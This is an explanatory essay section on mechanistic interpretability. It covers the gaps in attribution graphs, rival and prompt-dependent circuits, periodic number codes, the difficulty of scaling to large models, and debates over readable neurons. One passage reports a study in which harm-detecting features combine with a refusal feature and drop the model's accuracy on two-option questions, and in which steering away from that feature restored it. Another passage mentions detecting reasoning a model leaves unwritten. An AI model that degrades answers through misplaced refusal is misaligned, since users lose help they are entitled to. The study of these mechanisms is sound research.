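Anthropic's researchers have measured how much their attribution graphs miss. The best substitute network for a small 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens did not inflate the figure. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a substitute with 30 million features still had a normalised error of 21.7% in reproducing the MLP outputs.

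To study a single prompt, the researchers add the missing activity back in as "error nodes". The graph then matches the model's output exactly, but nobody can say what the error nodes represent. In graphs for the 18-layer model, features and input tokens accounted for about 80% of the input to the important nodes. A stricter score, which counts only paths explained all the way from the prompt to the answer, was 61%.

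The second score is lower because a longer path has more chances to include an error node. If features explain 80% of each step, they fully explain about 51% of a three-step path and 7% of a twelve-step path, which is the number of multiplications used to compute 1.00487^357. This comparison is rough because errors at different steps are not independent, but it suggests that a graph of the loan calculation would have large gaps.

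*What is the functional role of SAE errors* notes that error nodes often carry a significant share of the causal influence, especially on complex or rare prompts. Tests for calculation use unusual loans to rule out recall, so the graphs are likely to explain least on the prompts used in these tests.

The graphs also treat the attention patterns as fixed and don't explain them. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude when World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that was active on the correct option, but it did not show how the model had determined that 1945 was correct. A graph for the loan could likewise show that 0.005 reached the place where the model needed it, but not why attention selected that monthly rate instead of 360. That choice is part of substituting numbers into the formula, where a model can easily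 use the wrong one.

Later work shows that researchers can explain some of these choices. The query and the key behind an attention score are both largely sums of features, so the score splits into contributions from pairs:

score ≈ Σ a_i · b_j · w_ij

Here a_i is the activation of a feature at the current position, b_j is the activation of a feature at the earlier position, and w_ij measures how strongly that pair raises or lowers the attention score. If one pair contributes 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 and another contributes 1 × 2 × (−1) = −2, the score is 1.

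Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used such pairs to explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy on 129 two-option questions fell from 100% to 48.1% when the user added a harmful intention. Features that detect harm combined with a refusal feature to lower the attention on the correct option. Pushing the model's activity away from that refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

The researchers call this work preliminary, and it concerns refusals rather than arithmetic. The large number of feature pairs is also a difficulty. Claude 3.5 Haiku had about 235 active features per token, which allows up to about 55,000 pairs for one head and two positions.

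### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit can perfectly reproduce the same model's behaviour. Suppose a small network has to decide whether the sum of two whole numbers is odd, which happens when exactly one of them is odd. The network has four neurons, A, B, C and D. It adds the outputs of A, C and D, subtracts B's output, and answers "odd" if the total is above 0.5.

| Neuron | Fires when | Both even | Only first odd | Only second odd | Both odd |
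|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | At least one is odd | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Both are odd | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | Only the first is odd | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | Only the second is odd | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | A − B + C + D | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

With only A and B active, the totals are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the network is always right. The totals are the same with only C and D active. These two circuits share no neurons and follow different rules, but either one is sufficient, so neither is necessary.

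A researcher who stopped at the first sufficient circuit would report half of what the network does. We can easily test all 16 selections of neurons in this network, and 6 of them give perfect answers. Nobody could test every selection of the thousands of neurons in one layer of Llama-3-8B.

The tools for finding circuits can also favour the wrong circuit. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests the type of substitute network that Anthropic used for its graphs, in which a feature in one layer can write directly to all later layers. The test used a toy model that computed a logical rule in several steps, so the true circuit was known. The substitute matched the toy model's behaviour but replaced the chain of steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts. The usual penalty on many active features encouraged this.

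This kind of error can make a computed number look recalled. In the smaller loan question, a model might calculate interest of 400 and then add 250 to get 650. If a substitute network replaced both steps with one feature that responds to the question and outputs 650, the graph would resemble recall.

The choice of substitute affects how many steps the model appears to take. In Anthropic's measurements on the 18-layer model, paths from prompt to answer averaged 2.3 steps with features that write to all later layers, and 3.7 with features that write to only one. The researchers chose the first type partly because shorter paths are easier to read, and they acknowledge that it can hide steps the model takes.

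Researchers can rule out many rival circuits by intervening on the original model, for example by changing the interest from 400 to 410. But they can only rule out circuits that would produce different results under the interventions they try.

### Circuits that depend on the prompts

Circuit searches usually average over many prompts, on the assumption that the model handles them all the same way. Rai and colleagues tested what happens when that assumption is false. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct sums such as "10 + 50 =" and questions about which object is in which box. They then looked for a circuit of the most important 5% of the model's connections, using only the sums, only the box questions, or an equal mixture.

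| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on sums | Faithfulness on box questions |
|---|---|---|
| Sums | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Box questions | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

A negative score means the circuit did worse than the model with everything ablated. Each single-task circuit failed on the other task, so the two tasks use different mechanisms. The mixed circuit did well on both. Of its connections, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the one for sums, 55% only in the one for boxes, and 2% in neither. Its high faithfulness score didn't reveal that it combined two mechanisms.

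The same could happen with loans. Suppose half the prompts described textbook loans whose payments the model recalls, and half described unusual loans whose payments it calculates. A search could return one faithful circuit for "the loan formula", and someone studying that circuit might conclude that the model always combines recall and calculation, when it uses only one of them for each prompt.

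Even prompts for a single task can need different circuits. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing details such as the wording or the number of items. In 136 comparisons between two variants, across three models, they tested whether each variant's circuit also worked on the other. Both circuits transferred in 43 comparisons, only one in 86, and neither in 7. A circuit that Qwen2.5-7B used for questions about the first item in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth item.

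Circuits transferred more often in arithmetic than this overall result suggests. Both circuits transferred in three of the five arithmetic comparisons, and one did in the other two. But five comparisons on one model are too few to show that a model adds in the same way everywhere. A loan question also requires the model to find the right number for each letter. That task is more like the box questions, where circuits transferred less reliably.

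Rai and colleagues propose a method that measures which connections matter for each prompt, groups prompts with similar results, and then finds a separate circuit for each group. For loans, it might separate the textbook cases from the unusual ones without labels. The researchers treat these groups as hypotheses to test, because two prompts can depend on similar connections for different reasons.

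### Similar number codes, different abilities

Fu and colleagues studied the vectors that models store for the numbers 0 to 999 and found strong patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including gpt-oss, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Because these circular number codes have turned up in so many language models, it is more likely that ChatGPT uses them too. But much older word-embedding systems, which only assign a vector to each word, also had them, which weakens the case that ChatGPT calculates with them.

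A simple count of how often each number occurs in text also produced a repeating pattern, because people write round numbers such as 50 and 200 more often than the numbers around them. Counting how often numbers occur doesn't involve adding them, so the pattern alone is not evidence of calculation.

The researchers then trained several networks on the same text and used probes to read each number's remainder after division by 2 or 10. An LSTM is an older type of language network, and Gated DeltaNet is a recent alternative to the transformer. A score of 0 is no better than chance, and 100 is perfect.

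| Source of the codes | Remainder after division by 2 | Remainder after division by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | About 0 | About 0 |
| Frequency of each number in text | About 0 | About 0 |

All four had the periodic patterns, and the LSTM's period-10 pattern was even stronger than the transformer's.

A strong pattern can fail to separate the numbers. For example, each number could have the code r + B·m, where r is its remainder after division by 2 and m is how many whole twos it contains. With B = 0.1, the numbers 0 to 5 get the codes 0, 1, 0.1, 1.1, 0.2 and 1.2, so every odd number is above 0.5 and every even number is below it. With B = 1, the codes are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. Odd numbers are still higher by 1 on average, so the period-2 pattern is as strong as before, but the code no longer distinguishes 1 from 2 or 3 from 4.

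When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in a network's training text with a random one, keeping the overall frequencies the same, the patterns remained, but the probes did no better than chance. The network apparently needed to see numbers in meaningful contexts to encode them in a way that let a probe read their remainders.

This does not overturn the studies by Kantamneni and Tegmark and by Feucht and colleagues, who changed the codes and measured the effect on the model's output. But finding the same periods in gpt-oss is much weaker evidence, because it doesn't show that the model adds by rotating circles.

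### From small open models to ChatGPT

The most detailed accounts of how language models do arithmetic come from studying models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, while the larger gpt-oss model has 116.8 billion. The difference in ability matters just as much. A study of Llama-3-8B cannot show how GPT-5.5 multiplies four-digit numbers without written working, because that task is far beyond Llama-3-8B.

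Some findings hold across model sizes. Fu and colleagues could read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly in models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, even for numbers that take several tokens. ChatGPT's models therefore probably have usable codes of this kind too. The result is weaker evidence about how they calculate with these codes, because the steps seemed to differ even among the similar-sized models in Kantamneni and Tegmark's study.

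The computing time required limits how far outsiders can extend the detailed methods. Anthropic estimated that training a set of features would take about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. The larger model has 4.5 times as many parameters but needs about 18 times as many hours, partly because the estimate assumes more features and more training text. Outsiders could train these features only for an open model.

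Training to reason raises a different problem, because Feucht and colleagues studied a Llama model that had only been pretrained. A model trained to reason may keep its original mechanism for addition and use it in more places. Lindsey and colleagues found something similar for refusals. Claude's general feature for harmful requests draws on features for particular kinds of harm that Claude learned in pretraining. But post-training could also lead a model to write out a calculation it used to estimate in one step. Researchers could check which happens by tracing the same sums in an open model before and after this training.

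The length of a reply matters too, because an attribution graph explains only one token. Anthropic's researchers say they can usually understand the overall picture in a graph within one or two hours, not counting the experiments to check it. At that rate, explaining every token of a 300-token loan calculation would take 300 to 600 hours, and 10,000 tokens of hidden reasoning at least 10,000 hours. Most tokens would not need a full analysis, since many only repeat numbers or join sentences, but someone would first have to identify the important ones.

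The existing studies may also be more relevant when a model writes out its working. If it calculates a power in small steps, each step may be a short sum or product like those researchers have traced. The findings could therefore explain a line such as "974 + 8 = 982" better than they explain a payment given without working, though they would not explain why the model wrote that line.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If ChatGPT's models are improving in the same way, a single forward pass may include calculations that researchers have never observed in the published studies of smaller models.

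### Changing aims and the dispute over readable neurons

Two leading research teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. One of them, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to practical problems in AI safety, where it measures its progress with experiments.

On December 3, 2026, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had mainly tried to understand the full mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into components. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting problems that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning. The team still does basic research, but it no longer mainly seeks complete explanations of processes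 such as how Claude calculates.

Such changes across the field came amid disappointing results. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, teams that mapped the same model's features got different results. Features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague, and simpler methods often did better on practical tasks such as detecting lies.

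With this change, the people with access to Claude's weights may publish fewer detailed studies of arithmetic. But a tool that detects unwritten reasoning could also show whether a model had worked out the interest or the power before it wrote the payment.

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire is much more hopeful that networks can be fully explained. In an October 15, 2026 essay, he argued that most neurons are readable with good tools and enough effort. Many researchers had believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Their best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata says it detects a V shape that both share.

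Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes estimates from Cammarata's essay for Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Cammarata counts "neuron poles", apparently treating a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. He estimates that about 90% have one main role, often with minor related ones, another 7% or so have two related roles, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He also argues that larger models are easier to interpret because their neurons have narrower roles. If so, some of this work could be easier on a model the size of ChatGPT's than on an 8-billion-parameter model.

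Cammarata also returned to GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model with 307,200 neurons. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons when he worked at OpenAI in 2023. With newer AI tools, he now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Mowshowitz calls the essay important but warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

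Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes him as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also worries that knowing some of what a neuron does cannot guarantee a complete picture, because the neuron may have a different effect in combination with others. Cammarata calls the estimates for language models preliminary, and a technical paper is still to come.

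Nanda's point about combinations applies to arithmetic, where neurons that look like separate heuristics when examined individually can form a circle as a group. A complete list of what each neuron in ChatGPT responds to could therefore help someone find a stored payment of 1,199.10, but to explain a calculated one, they would also need to know how the neurons combine.
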